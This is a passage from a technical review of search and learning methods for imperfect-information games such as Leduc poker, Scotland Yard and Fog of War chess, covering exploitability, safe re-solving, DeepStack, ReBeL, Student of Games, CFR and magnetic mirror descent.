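| 10 | 1,738 / 2,555 / 2,360 | 1,213 / 1,195 / 1,245 | 697 / 601 / 632 | 490 / 485 / 480 |
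| 13 | 1,799 / 2,517 / 2,598 | 1,218 / 1,292 / 1,227 | 741 / 759 / 744 | 511 / 465 / 470 |
| 20 | 1,821 / 2,830 / 2,349 | 1,350 / 1,456 / 1,342 | 859 / 962 / 991 | 572 / 505 / 505 |
| 26 | 1,888 / 2,861 / 2,669 | 1,448 / 1,747 / 1,568 | 966 / 1,029 / 1,057 | 631 / 575 / 570 |

Each tenfold increase in simulations reduced exploitability by a smaller amount. The best result fell from 1,738 at 10 simulations to 1,094 at 100, 601 at 1,000 and 465 at 10,000. With 100 simulations or fewer, every setting was more exploitable than folding every hand, which has an exploitability of 1,000. The last tenfold increase lowered the best result by 23%. If each further tenfold increase also lowered it by 23%, the search would need about 100 billion simulations per decision to match the best A2C agent's 78. This estimate is optimistic if the search is settling on wrong answers, as in the Kuhn examples, because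 its exploitability would then level off well above zero.

The results depended heavily on the exploration constant, C. With C = 1 and play in proportion to visits, exploitability went from 1,323 to 1,348 when the search ran ten times as many simulations. Each figure is an average over only five policies, reported without a margin of error, so the rise may be noise, but there was clearly no improvement. A hand of Leduc can win or lose up to 13 chips. If the bonus for rarely tried actions is worth only about a chip, a few unlucky results can keep the search from returning to a good action for a long time. The best constants at 1,000 and 10,000 simulations were 10 and 13, close to the largest possible payoff. Cowling and colleagues used 0.7 in all their games and found that the exact value made little difference over a fair range. Using that constant in poker, with payoffs in chips, would probably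 produce a much worse player.

The choice of rule mattered most in short searches. At 10 simulations, for all seven constants, playing in proportion to visits was the least exploitable rule and playing the most visited action was worse than random play. Ten simulations give little evidence about which action is best, so spreading the probability is safer. At 10,000 simulations, playing in proportion to visits was the best rule only at C = 5, and the rules differed by less than 50 mbb/h at the two best constants. Proportional play is the only one of the three rules that mixes actions within a single search, but it brought no clear benefit in these longer searches. Its proportions also include visits made purely to explore, so it sometimes plays actions that the search has already found to be bad.

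These figures may somewhat overstate how exploitable such a program is in practice. Each figure comes from five fixed policies, but a program that runs a new search in every hand makes choices that vary with the search's random draws. An opponent can prepare only for the average of those choices. A best response to an average policy can never win more than the average of what separate best responses would win against each policy. The difference is probably largest after short searches, which are the most erratic. At 10,000 simulations, the choices should vary mainly where two actions have similar values.

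### Online Outcome Sampling and matches that exploitable programs win

Lisý and colleagues built Online Outcome Sampling, a search whose strategy approaches equilibrium as computation time grows. It starts every simulation at the beginning of the game, even when the real game is well under way. Each simulation plays out one complete game and updates the regrets for the decisions along the way. The search chooses later actions by regret matching and recommends the average policy over all its simulations.

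Most simulations that start from the first deal never reach the current situation, so the program steers a fixed share of them there (90% in the matches below). To correct for this, it gives less weight to the outcomes it has made more likely. The unsteered simulations update its estimates for earlier decisions, including those that would have led the game elsewhere. The convergence proof requires that some simulations always remain unsteered.

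The paper compares this method with information-set search in three games: Liar's Dice, a poker game similar to Leduc, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes and learn only who won each bid. When the searches ran from the start of the game, UCT's visit proportions first became less exploitable and then more exploitable in all three games. Lisý and colleagues used visit proportions here because always playing the most visited action would often have been maximally exploitable in these games. Information-set search with regret matching did not get worse in this test, but it improved more slowly at first.

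They also estimated exploitability when the programs search afresh at each move, by pooling the results of 500 matches. In Goofspiel, both forms of information-set search became more exploitable as thinking time rose from 0.1 to 1.6 seconds per move, while Online Outcome Sampling was much less exploitable throughout. In the poker game, however, the information-set searches were less exploitable at these short times, which Online Outcome Sampling's convergence guarantee does not rule out.

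In matches of 13-card Goofspiel with one second per move, information-set search with UCT won about 70% of its games against Online Outcome Sampling. In the small poker game, with a tenth of a second per move, it won by about half a chip per hand after adjusting for seat advantage. An exact equilibrium player could not lose on average across both seats, so Online Outcome Sampling must still have been some way from equilibrium. With five seconds per move, Online Outcome Sampling raised its share of wins in 13-card Goofspiel to 35%. In a larger version of Liar's Dice, also with five seconds, it beat UCT when moving first and tied when moving second.

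In the smaller Goofspiel game, with six cards, the first player had 63% of the wins when two UCT programs played each other, although the game is balanced. The second player has more hidden information to deal with and handled it badly. Online Outcome Sampling held UCT to about 50% from either seat, but it did not exploit UCT's weakness.

Heinrich and Silver found that UCT could also do well in a full-sized game. They grouped similar hands to make two-player limit Texas hold'em smaller, then trained UCT and Smooth UCT for two weeks each on a single processor thread. Each method then played the action with the highest estimated value against programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. UCT beat the six weakest programs by between 93 and 789 mbb/h. Each method lost to five of the top seven. Head-to-head, Smooth UCT won by only about 5 mbb/h. UCT had moved away from equilibrium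 in the toy games, but in matches it was nearly as good as Smooth UCT, which had approached equilibrium, and it was slightly ahead during the first three days of training.

### PimBot in Scotland Yard

Schmid and colleagues tested a strong determinizing program in Scotland Yard, a much longer board game in which a team of detectives chases a fugitive, Mr. X, across a map of London. The detectives see Mr. X's location only in certain rounds, but they always see what kind of transport he uses. The program, PimBot, was the leading one for Scotland Yard and combines determinization and Monte Carlo tree search with rules of thumb specific to the game. It had won 34 of 50 games against the computer player in the Nintendo DS version.

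Student of Games, using 400 simulations per search, won 55% of its games against PimBot using 10 million. These counts do not show which program used more computation, because Student of Games evaluates positions with a trained neural network and does more work per simulation. They are a fair measure for comparing PimBot with itself, and it showed no improvement when given 10 million simulations instead of 1 million.

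Strategy fusion would produce such a plateau, because a determinizing search repeats the same error in every sample. But PimBot's rules of thumb could also be limiting its play, or it may have improved in ways that would show only against other opponents. Nobody measured PimBot's exploitability, so we can't tell from its 45% share of wins how badly it would do against an opponent designed to beat it.

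## Why the value of a position depends on play elsewhere in the game

A chess player can find the best move in a half-finished game without knowing how the pieces got there. Chess programs rely on this when they analyse a position on its own, store the result and reuse it. In a game with hidden information, a program that analyses one branch in isolation can get the wrong answer even with unlimited time. Frank and Basin named this problem *non-locality*.

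### A coin toss with two sets of prices

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, demonstrate this dependence with a small game. The first player tosses a coin and looks at it, but the second player can't see it. The first player then either sells the coin or plays on. Selling earns the first player $0.50 if the coin landed heads and costs $0.50 if it landed tails. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses how the coin landed, winning $1 from the first player if the guess is right and losing $1 if wrong.

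Let p be the chance that the second player guesses heads. Playing on is then worth 1 − 2p to a first player with heads and 2p − 1 to one with tails. The first player compares these values with the sale prices:

| Chance of guessing heads | Best choice with heads | Best choice with tails | First player's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Play, +$1 | Sell, −$0.50 | $0.25 |
| 25% | Either, +$0.50 | Either, −$0.50 | $0 |
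| 50% | Sell, +$0.50 | Play, $0 | $0.25 |
| 100% | Sell, +$0.50 | Play, +$1 | $0.75 |

The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. No other policy does better, because the first player can always average zero by selling every coin.

If the sale prices are swapped, so that selling tails earns $0.50 and selling heads costs $0.50, the second player should now guess heads 75% of the time, even though the rules and payoffs of the guessing branch are the same as before. A second player who still guessed heads 25% of the time would lose $0.50 per game to a best response.

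Knowing the odds of heads and tails isn't enough to work out how often the second player should guess heads. At equilibrium in the original game, the first player plays on equally often with either side, so every guess breaks even, and nothing inside the branch favours guessing heads 25% of the time over any other frequency. The 25% comes from the sale prices. If the second player guesses heads more often than that, the first player gains by playing on only with tails, and if less often, by playing on only with heads. Mixing frequencies in Kuhn poker also depend on the opponent's payoffs, but here those payoffs come from selling, which the first player has already turned down when the second player guesses.

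### Stored values that move

Q-learning and depth-limited search both replace the rest of the game with a stored number. In the coin game, the first player's value for playing on with heads depends on what that player does with tails, which is a different information state. If the first player mostly plays on with tails, the second player learns to guess tails, and the value of playing on with heads rises towards +$1. If the first player responds by playing on with heads more often, the second player switches to guessing heads, and the value falls towards −$1. A learner that updates its earlier decisions from an old value is therefore using a number that changes in its own strategy have made wrong.

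A learner can still store values for each information state if it keeps updating them. For example, counterfactual regret minimization recalculates its values from the players' current policies on every iteration. A critic's estimates can also stay up to date if regularization makes the policies change slowly.

A chess program that looked one move ahead with exact values would play perfectly, but in an imperfect-information game, even exact and current values may not be enough for a search that looks only a few moves ahead. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The optimal policy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. At equilibrium, every move is worth zero, so a search that looks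 one move ahead, like a greedy Q-learner, cannot tell from the values how often to play each move. If it breaks the tie by mixing evenly, an opponent who always plays rock wins an average of a third of a point per round.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that a value network needs the probabilities of each player's possible private cards as well as the public history, such as the bets so far. Without those probabilities, a position has no well-defined value.

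### Counterfactual values

The methods that repair this problem use a special kind of action value. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, define the *counterfactual value* of taking action a in information state s as

v(s, a) = Σ (others' probability of z) × (own probability of z after a) × (payoff at z)

The sum covers every way z that the game can end after the player takes a in s. The first factor is the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and opponent actions that lead to z. The second is the same product for the player's own actions after a. The formula leaves out the player's own probability of reaching s, as in counterfactual regret minimization.

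An ordinary action value Q(s, a), as in Q-learning, is the average payoff over the games that do reach s. The two are related by

v(s, a) = w(s) × Q(s, a)

where w(s) is the probability that chance and the opponent allow the player to reach s. Both rank the actions within an information state in the same order, but only counterfactual values show how much each information state matters to the whole game.

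Suppose the second player guesses heads 25% of the time and the first player always sells. The ordinary value of playing on with heads is $0.50. Its counterfactual value is $0.25, because the coin lands heads half the time. Playing on adds nothing to the first player's actual winnings, because the first player never does it. But the first player could start at any time, and the counterfactual value measures how much playing on with heads would then earn per game, before subtracting what selling would have earned. A player who wants to be hard to exploit has to keep these values low for every private state the opponent might have, including those in which the opponent doesn't currently enter the branch.

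Some papers, including Brown and Sandholm's, divide the counterfactual value by w(s), which turns it back into an average for a player who has already reached s.

### Why exact equilibrium values jump

Schmid and colleagues use matching pennies to show why exact equilibrium values are a bad training target for a network that must evaluate any set of beliefs. The first player, who wins if the coins match, has already laid down a coin, which shows heads with probability 0.501. The second player's only best reply is to play tails every time, which makes heads worth −1 to the first player and tails worth +1. If the probability falls by just 0.002, to 0.499, the only best reply is to play heads every time, and the values become +1 and −1, so both have moved across the whole range of payoffs.

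The first player's *average* winnings are −0.002 in both cases. If b is the probability of heads, the average against a best reply is −|2b − 1|, which peaks at b = 1/2 and falls in a straight line on either side. The separate values of heads and tails depend on the slope of this graph, so they flip when b crosses 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every reply is equally good, and heads can have any value from −1 to +1. Brown and colleagues prove that, in general, a given set of beliefs has one equilibrium value for the game as a whole, but the values of the individual information states correspond to slopes and may not be unique. The equilibrium of matching pennies is at b = 1/2, so a network trained on exact values would have to learn a sudden jump at the point where good play takes place.

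Schmid and colleagues avoid the jump by accepting the values of any policy that is close to a best reply. If the second player mixes evenly, heads and tails are both worth zero, and the second player gives up only 0.002. Schmid and colleagues describe a value network's error with two terms. The first, ε, is the regret of some reference policy, or how much more a player could gain by replying perfectly. The second, ξ, is the distance between the network's outputs and that policy's values. In this example, a network that outputs zero for both coins has ε = 0.002 and ξ = 0. Under an earlier measure that compared outputs only with exact equilibrium values, the same outputs had an error of 2.

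### Public belief states

A position in poker has a well-defined value only if its description includes the players' beliefs. Brown and colleagues explain this with a game in which each player gets one private card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise. Suppose only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Everyone can then work out the probability that each player holds each card.

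If the players know each other's policies, this game is strategically identical to the original, but nobody has private information. A position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each of the 52 cards each player might hold. This combination of public information and beliefs is called a *public belief state*. To act, a player now announces 156 probabilities, three for each card.

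In Kuhn poker, when the over-bluffing first player from the first section bets, they could hold a king or a jack. If they never bluffed, the same bet would mean they must hold a king. The public history is the same in both cases, but the public belief states and their values differ.

Searching through public belief states like chess positions is possible in principle but impractical, because each announcement is a long list of continuous numbers and a program can't try them one by one. The programs below instead search the original game with a method such as counterfactual regret minimization, and use the beliefs only to evaluate the positions where the search stops.

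### Re-solving one branch safely

A program also needs a method to compute its policy for a branch once play reaches it. The simplest method is *unsafe* re-solving, which takes the current beliefs as fixed and finds the best play given them.

Brown and Sandholm use the coin game to show how unsafe re-solving can fail. They start from a rough policy, or blueprint, for each player. In the blueprint, the first player plays on 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails, so the coin shows heads 60% of the time when they play on. The second player guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which costs $1. Unsafe re-solving replaces the second player's strategy with guessing heads every time, since heads is more likely. But the first player can respond by playing on only with tails.

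*Safe* re-solving protects against this response by giving the opponent a way out:

1. For each private state the opponent might have, the program stores the most that the opponent could win in this branch against the existing policy.
2. It builds a small auxiliary game that deals the opponent a private state. The probabilities come from chance and the program's own earlier play, and do not assume anything about how the opponent has played.
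3. The opponent either takes the stored value and stops, or enters the branch.
4. The program solves this game and uses its own half of the solution.

A policy that gives the opponent too much in any one private state now does badly, because the opponent enters the branch in that state and takes the stored value in the others. Burch and colleagues prove that an exact solution never makes the overall policy more exploitable.

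In the coin game, the opponent's stored values are $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The program can prevent the opponent from exceeding either value by guessing heads between 50% and 75% of the time, or by keeping the blueprint, including its forfeits. A variant called Maxmargin pushes the opponent's values as far below the stored ones as it can, which means guessing heads 62.5% of the time.

| Second player's policy | Chance of guessing heads | What a best response wins |
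|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, with 25% forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin with the blueprint's values | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Safe re-solving with equilibrium values | 25% | $0 |

The last row shows how much the stored values matter. At equilibrium, the first player's expected payoff is $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. If the program stores these numbers, the only policy that keeps the first player within both limits is to guess heads exactly 25% of the time. A few numbers can thus contain all the information a player needs about the rest of the game. The blueprint's value of $0 for heads is unnecessarily strict, since a first player with heads can earn $0.50 by selling anyway. Brown and Sandholm's method, *reach* subgame solving, relaxes such limits by accounting for the better alternatives that the opponent has passed up.

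Burch and colleagues tested safe re-solving in Leduc poker. They computed a nearly exact equilibrium, threw away the policy for the second betting round, and rebuilt it from the stored values. With safe re-solving, exploitability fell towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of solver iterations. With an unsafe method, it levelled off at about 80 mbb/h, close to the best A2C agent's 78, even though the first-round policy was almost perfect.

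They also tried to improve a Leduc policy with an exploitability of 382 mbb/h. Safe re-solving reduced this to between 230 and 290, while the unsafe method raised it to 390. Yet the unsafe version won slightly more in matches against the original policy, by about 4 mbb/h, so judging by match results alone would have favoured the more exploitable policy.

Unsafe re-solving does not always do badly. Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in a shortened version of no-limit Texas hold'em, starting from policies that treated similar hands as identical. The coarser policy sorted the hands into 200 groups and the finer one into 30,000. The table gives the exploitability in mbb/h:

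| Method | 200 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 284 | 41 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 66 | 397 |
| Basic safe re-solving | 180 | 23 |
| Reach solving with estimated equilibrium values | 49 | 9 |

With the coarse policy, unsafe re-solving helped far more than the basic safe method. With the fine policy, it made a fairly good player almost ten times as exploitable. Brown and Sandholm's best method had the best results with both policies, but its guarantee is weaker because it depends on the accuracy of the estimated values. Safe methods can also be conservative, and Brown and colleagues note that earlier competitive poker programs all used unsafe search at least in part. A developer who can't measure exploitability can't easily tell which of the two cases a new game resembles.

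### DeepStack and ReBeL

Re-solving to the end of a large game takes too long, so the search has to stop early and use a value network. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, combined this with safe re-solving. The program stores two lists rather than a complete policy: the probability that it would hold each possible hand given its own play so far, and a limit on what the opponent can win with each hand. Whenever it has to act, it solves a new auxiliary game based on these lists.

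After its own action, DeepStack updates the probabilities of its possible hands by Bayes' rule and takes the opponent's new values from the search it just ran. After a new public card, it uses the values it computed for that card and removes hands the card makes impossible. After an opponent's action, it changes nothing, because the stored opponent values are limits that already cover whatever the opponent could have done. The program therefore doesn't have to estimate the opponent's policy.

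Where the search stops, DeepStack's network takes the pot size, the public cards and both players' hand probabilities, and returns a value for every hand each player might hold. The solver changes both players' policies on each iteration, so the program queries the network again with the new probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the same method would keep the values of the three moves from staying fixed at zero, because the value of rock would fall if the solver played it too often.

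Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's error is below ε and the solver runs for T iterations, exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. They acknowledge that DeepStack loses this guarantee because it considers only a few bet sizes in order to play at normal speed.

DeepStack learned its values from millions of randomly generated poker situations, and choosing them well took expert knowledge. Brown and colleagues' *ReBeL* generates its own training situations through self-play. It solves a limited part of the game from the current public belief state, adds the values to its training data, moves to one of the belief states at the edge of the search, and repeats. In a shortened Texas hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while the self-play network did about as well as 125 iterations of counterfactual regret minimization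 on the whole game.

ReBeL also makes its search safe in a different way, by randomizing when the search stops. The solver produces a sequence of policies whose average approaches equilibrium. During play, ReBeL stops at a random iteration and acts as if both players were using the policies from that iteration. The policy from any single iteration can be highly exploitable. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, the search may return "always rock", as long as it does so 40% of the time. An opponent who knows the program but not its random choices faces the average policy, which Brown and colleagues prove is close to equilibrium if the network is accurate.

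In Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.024. Solving the whole game with 1,024 iterations of counterfactual regret minimization gave an exploitability of 0.002, so relying on learned values still made play more exploitable, but only small games can be solved whole.

### Student of Games and its guarantee

*Student of Games* combines DeepStack's safe re-solving with self-play training similar to ReBeL's, and its search grows its tree as it runs, like Monte Carlo tree search. The search alternates between updating both players' policies throughout the current tree, using a version of counterfactual regret minimization, and simulating a path through the tree to add new public states at the end. In games like chess it adds one action at a time, but in games with hidden information it adds all of them, because good play may need to mix them. During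 training, the algorithm saves some of the belief states that the network evaluated and later solves them with new searches to produce better training values.

This is *sound* search, meaning that the resulting play provably approaches a Nash equilibrium as computation and value accuracy grow. Schmid and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the complete policy is at most

(5D + 2) × ( F(ε + ξ) + N U √(A/T) )

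| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | Number of times the program re-solves after its first search |
| F | Limit on the number of public states at the edge of the search, where the network supplies values |
| ε, ξ | The value network's two error terms, as defined above |
| N | Limit on the number of information states inside the search tree |
| U | Largest difference in counterfactual value between any two policies |
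| A | Largest number of actions in any information state |
| T | Number of search iterations |

The 2 comes from the first search, one for each player's regret. Each re-solve adds at most five times the amount in the outer brackets, because its own errors add to those in the values stored by the previous search. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the length of the game, not exponentially.

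Quadrupling the number of iterations halves the second part inside the brackets but does not reduce the first, F(ε + ξ), which falls only if the network improves. Information-set Monte Carlo tree search has no comparable guarantee.

The bound is too loose to predict actual exploitability. One example assumes a perfect network, a single search with no re-solving, 100 information states, three actions and a U of 1 chip. After 100 iterations, the formula allows an exploitability of about 35 chips, even though a player can lose at most 13 in a hand of Leduc. Lowering the bound to A2C's 78 mbb/h would take about 20 million iterations. The theorem proves what the search converges to, but experiments are needed to measure how fast it converges in practice.

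In Leduc, Schmid and colleagues tested networks from different stages of one training run with different amounts of search. They built complete policies by searching every public state in order, so that each search took account of earlier ones, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. Exploitability fell quickly as training went on, and more simulations reduced it further for the same network. They found the same pattern on a small Scotland Yard map. They present these results as curves, without a final figure for Leduc. Information-set search also improved with more simulations in Leduc, so the falling curves support the theorem but are not enough to establish it.

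Student of Games uses a search method that is sound for imperfect-information games, but this makes it less efficient in games that don't need that soundness, such as Go. It won only 2 of 400 Go games against a version of AlphaZero that used half as many simulations per move. AlphaZero follows one path through its tree in each simulation, while Student of Games repeatedly updates the whole tree, so its computation can grow with the square of the number of iterations.

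### Games with too many private states to list

The biggest obstacle is the number of private states. DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games all need a probability and a value for everything each player might be hiding. That means 1,326 possible hands per player in Texas hold'em and 199 possible locations for Mr. X in Scotland Yard. Both numbers are manageable, but in many games players hide far more than two cards or one location.

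Fog of War chess is an extreme case. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that a single information state often contains a million positions and can contain a billion. A public belief state is larger still, because it has to cover what each player might think the other believes, and so on. It can contain 10¹⁸ positions, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player hold'em.

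Their program, Obscuro, keeps a list of the positions that fit its own observations, usually no more than a million, instead of building this set. For each search, it samples at most a few hundred of them and adds positions from its previous search, except those that each player knows both have ruled out. This lets Obscuro consider what the opponent might believe, and even bluff, without following the chain of beliefs further. It solves the resulting small game with a version of counterfactual regret minimization while expanding the tree.

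Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and beat human players, including the top-ranked one. But Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the search is not always sound, because a discarded position can affect the right decision, just as the sale prices did in the coin game. Obscuro also evaluates positions at the edge of its search with Stockfish, a chess engine designed for games in which both players see the whole board. These values don't account for players' beliefs, so the search has to look far enough ahead for the error not to matter much.

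Other recent work focuses on the beliefs themselves. *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025) represents what a player knows as a set of constraints and estimates the probabilities with belief propagation, a general-purpose algorithm, so developers don't have to write inference rules for each game. *MAPLE* (2026) adapts AlphaZero to hidden information by sampling possible positions, using a learned model to favour those most consistent with the player's observations. This should make the evaluations more accurate, because uniform sampling often produces positions that are far from the truth. Better sampling would help a search that calls too often with the queen in Kuhn poker, but it wouldn't be enough in the coin game, where a second player with perfectly accurate beliefs still can't tell how often to guess heads.

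## Learning methods that lower exploitability

In matching pennies, the policies of self-play learners circle the equilibrium, while their average policy stays close to it. A developer can use the average policy or change the updates so that the latest policy stops circling. For about a decade, most researchers who adapted deep reinforcement learning to games with hidden information used some form of averaging.

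### Fictitious play and NFSP

Fictitious play repeatedly adds a best response to each player's average policy. It provably approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but it takes a lot of computation in large games, where finding each best response is a complete reinforcement learning problem. Progress also slows because the new policy in round t gets a weight of 1/t, so round 1,000 can move the average by only a thousandth. When Heinrich and Silver tried constant weights instead in exact fictitious play, larger weights gave faster early progress, but exploitability then levelled off.

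Their neural version, *neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP), avoids solving a new problem in every round by learning the best response and the average at the same time. Each agent has two networks and two memories:

1. Before each game, the agent chooses which network to play with. With probability 0.1 it uses a DQN network, its current attempt at a best response. Otherwise it uses an average-policy network.
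2. It stores all its decisions and their results in the first memory, which holds the latest 200,000, and trains the DQN network on them.
3. If it played the game with the DQN network, it also adds its decisions to the second memory, which holds two million.
4. It trains the average-policy network to imitate the decisions in the second memory.

After training, the agent plays with the average-policy network. The second memory uses *reservoir sampling*, which replaces old entries at random so that every decision the agent has sent to it is equally likely to remain. The memory therefore represents the whole training run. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent decisions, learning diverged. During training, the agent also has to play some games with the DQN network, or it would have no new best-response behaviour to imitate.

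In Leduc, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what exact fictitious play reaches after 1,000 rounds. Heinrich and Silver's definition suggests that they averaged the two players' losses, which would make this 60 mbb/h. If they added the losses, as in their Smooth UCT paper, it would be 30. Either figure is below the best A2C agent's 78, even though NFSP learns its best responses with DQN, which was highly exploitable on its own.

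NFSP also learned to play limit Texas hold'em, with no advice about which hands are strong. It lost to the top three programs of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition by 52, 17 and 14 mbb/h, whereas a player who always folds loses 750. In these matches, the agent always took the action with the highest probability under its average policy. During training, this deterministic version lost about 20 mbb/h to one of the three programs, while the average policy itself lost about 50. However, the convergence guarantee of fictitious play applies only to the average policy.

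Newer test results for NFSP have been less favorable. In *BluffJAX*, two versions that learn their best responses with PPO and PQN usually failed to break even against a trained ReBeL agent in two-player Texas hold'em, despite using twice as many training samples.

### Double oracle and PSRO

*Double oracle* keeps a pool of policies for each player. Each round, it computes the average result of every pairing, finds a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by these results (the *metagame*), and adds to each player's pool a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture. To play, it draws one policy from the player's equilibrium mixture and follows it for the whole game.

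Suppose both pools in rock-paper-scissors start with "always rock". The best response is "always paper". With rock and paper in the pools, the metagame equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next best response is "always scissors". Adding scissors makes the metagame the full game, whose equilibrium is the even mix. Double oracle finishes after three policies, while fictitious play only approaches the even mix gradually. However, double oracle's intermediate equilibrium, "always paper", is as exploitable as the starting policy, because a metagame equilibrium protects a player only against policies already in the pool.

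Double oracle has to end because a finite game has a finite number of deterministic policies, but that number can be very large. In Leduc, each player has 144 information states with at least two actions in each, and therefore more than 10⁴³ deterministic policies. Rudolph and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhang and Sandholm that proves double oracle can need exponentially many rounds.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) replaces the exact best responses in double oracle with policies trained by reinforcement learning. It estimates the result of each pairing of the players' policies by playing games between them. At 1,000 games per pairing, the default in OpenSpiel's example, a table for 20 policies per player takes 400,000 games, not counting training. If training stops too early to find a best response, PSRO may miss the policy that would have exposed a weakness. In one experiment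 in *Reinforcement Learning*, a PPO agent trained against a fixed PSRO policy beat it 97% of the time from one side and 88% from the other.

PSRO's growing pool of strategies can still be an advantage. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) tests learning methods in games where an action is a number from a continuous range. In one of these games, PSRO came closer to equilibrium than the paper's own regularized policy gradient, because PSRO kept adding strategies to its mixture.

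### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) does not need best responses. Each iteration has four steps:

1. It computes the counterfactual value of every action in every information state, given both players' current policies.
2. For each action, it adds the difference between that value and the value of the current policy to a running total.
3. It sets the new policy in each information state by applying regret matching to these totals.
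4. It adds the new policy to the average, weighted by the player's own probability of reaching each information state.

Counterfactual values weight information states in a way that makes low regret in each state imply low regret in the whole game. The average policies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

Rudolph and colleagues compared exact versions of fictitious play and CFR on small board games with hidden moves. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players cannot see each other's marks. In Dark Hex, they try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's pieces. Players who try to use an occupied cell must choose another one, but in the "abrupt" versions of these games they lose the turn. A win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the table gives the exploitability after 512 iterations on 3 × 3 boards:

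| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.193 | 0.102 | 0.287 |
| CFR | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| CFR+ | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

CFR+ resets negative cumulative regrets to zero, and discounted CFR gives less weight to old regrets. After the same number of iterations, fictitious play was between 6 and 18 times as exploitable as ordinary CFR, and hundreds of times as exploitable as discounted CFR in two of the three games.

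Exact CFR has to go through the whole game on every iteration. Deep variants use sampled games and neural networks instead. A learner that sees only one line of play has to scale up the result to make up for the lines it did not sample. If it explores three actions evenly at each of ten decisions, it may have to multiply a payoff by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. These rare, enormous numbers average out correctly in theory, but a network has trouble learning from them. ESCHER, a deep variant from 2023, avoids the multiplication by learning a value function, but it has to explore with a fixed, uniformly random policy, which in a long game seldom reaches the situations that matter.

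### Magnetic mirror descent, term by term

CFR, fictitious play and double oracle all leave the developer with the job of extracting an average or mixture. Regularized methods aim to make the latest policy good enough to use. *Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), which Sokota and others introduced in 2023, chooses the new policy in each information state as follows:

new π = the policy π that maximizes Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, old π)

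KL(π, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)), a measure of how far π is from ρ. It is zero when the two are the same. The three terms have different jobs:

- Σ π(a) q(a) is the player's expected winnings, where q(a) is the current value of action a. Alone, it would make the player switch at once to the highest-valued action.
- α KL(π, ρ) is the cost of moving away from a reference policy ρ, the "magnet". If ρ is an even mix of actions, this works like an entropy bonus with coefficient α.
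- (1/η) KL(π, old π) is the cost of moving away from the previous policy. A small step size η makes this cost high and the update small.

Solving for the maximum gives

new π(a) ∝ [ old π(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × exp(η q(a)) ]^(1/(1 + αη))

With α = 0, this is the multiplicative weights update, which spirals away from mixed equilibria.

In matching pennies, let L₁ and L₂ be each player's log-odds of playing heads, which are both zero at equilibrium. With an even mix as the magnet, the update close to equilibrium is approximately

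new L₁ = (L₁ + ηL₂) / (1 + αη)

new L₂ = (L₂ − ηL₁) / (1 + αη)

so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 + η²) / (1 + αη)²

At η = 0.1, this factor is 1.01 when α = 0, so the players spiral outward. Raising α to 0.1 makes it 1/1.01, and they spiral inward at the same rate. The turning point is near α = 0.05, half the step size. The general proof also requires a stronger pull for larger steps. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition as α > μηL², where L limits how sharply incentives change when the policies change and μ is a constant that depends on the choice of penalty.

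### The price of the pull

The even mix happens to be the equilibrium of matching pennies, so the magnet pulls the players towards the right answer. In most games it doesn't. Suppose a match on heads wins player 1 three points instead of one. At equilibrium, both players should now choose heads one third of the time. MMD with an even magnet converges to a different pair of policies:

| Strength of pull, α | Player 1's chance of heads | Player 2's chance of heads | Exploitability |
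|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 31.1% | 0.155 |
| 0.1 | 34.6% | 32.3% | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 33.4% | 33.2% | 0.002 |

Once α is small, making the pull ten times weaker cuts exploitability to about a tenth. But a smaller α also requires a smaller step size, and the spiral tightens more slowly. Even with the best constant step size, halving the distance to the target takes about 250 steps at α = 0.1 and about 25,000 at α = 0.01. Training is therefore much faster if it starts with a strong pull and large steps, then reduces both along the way.

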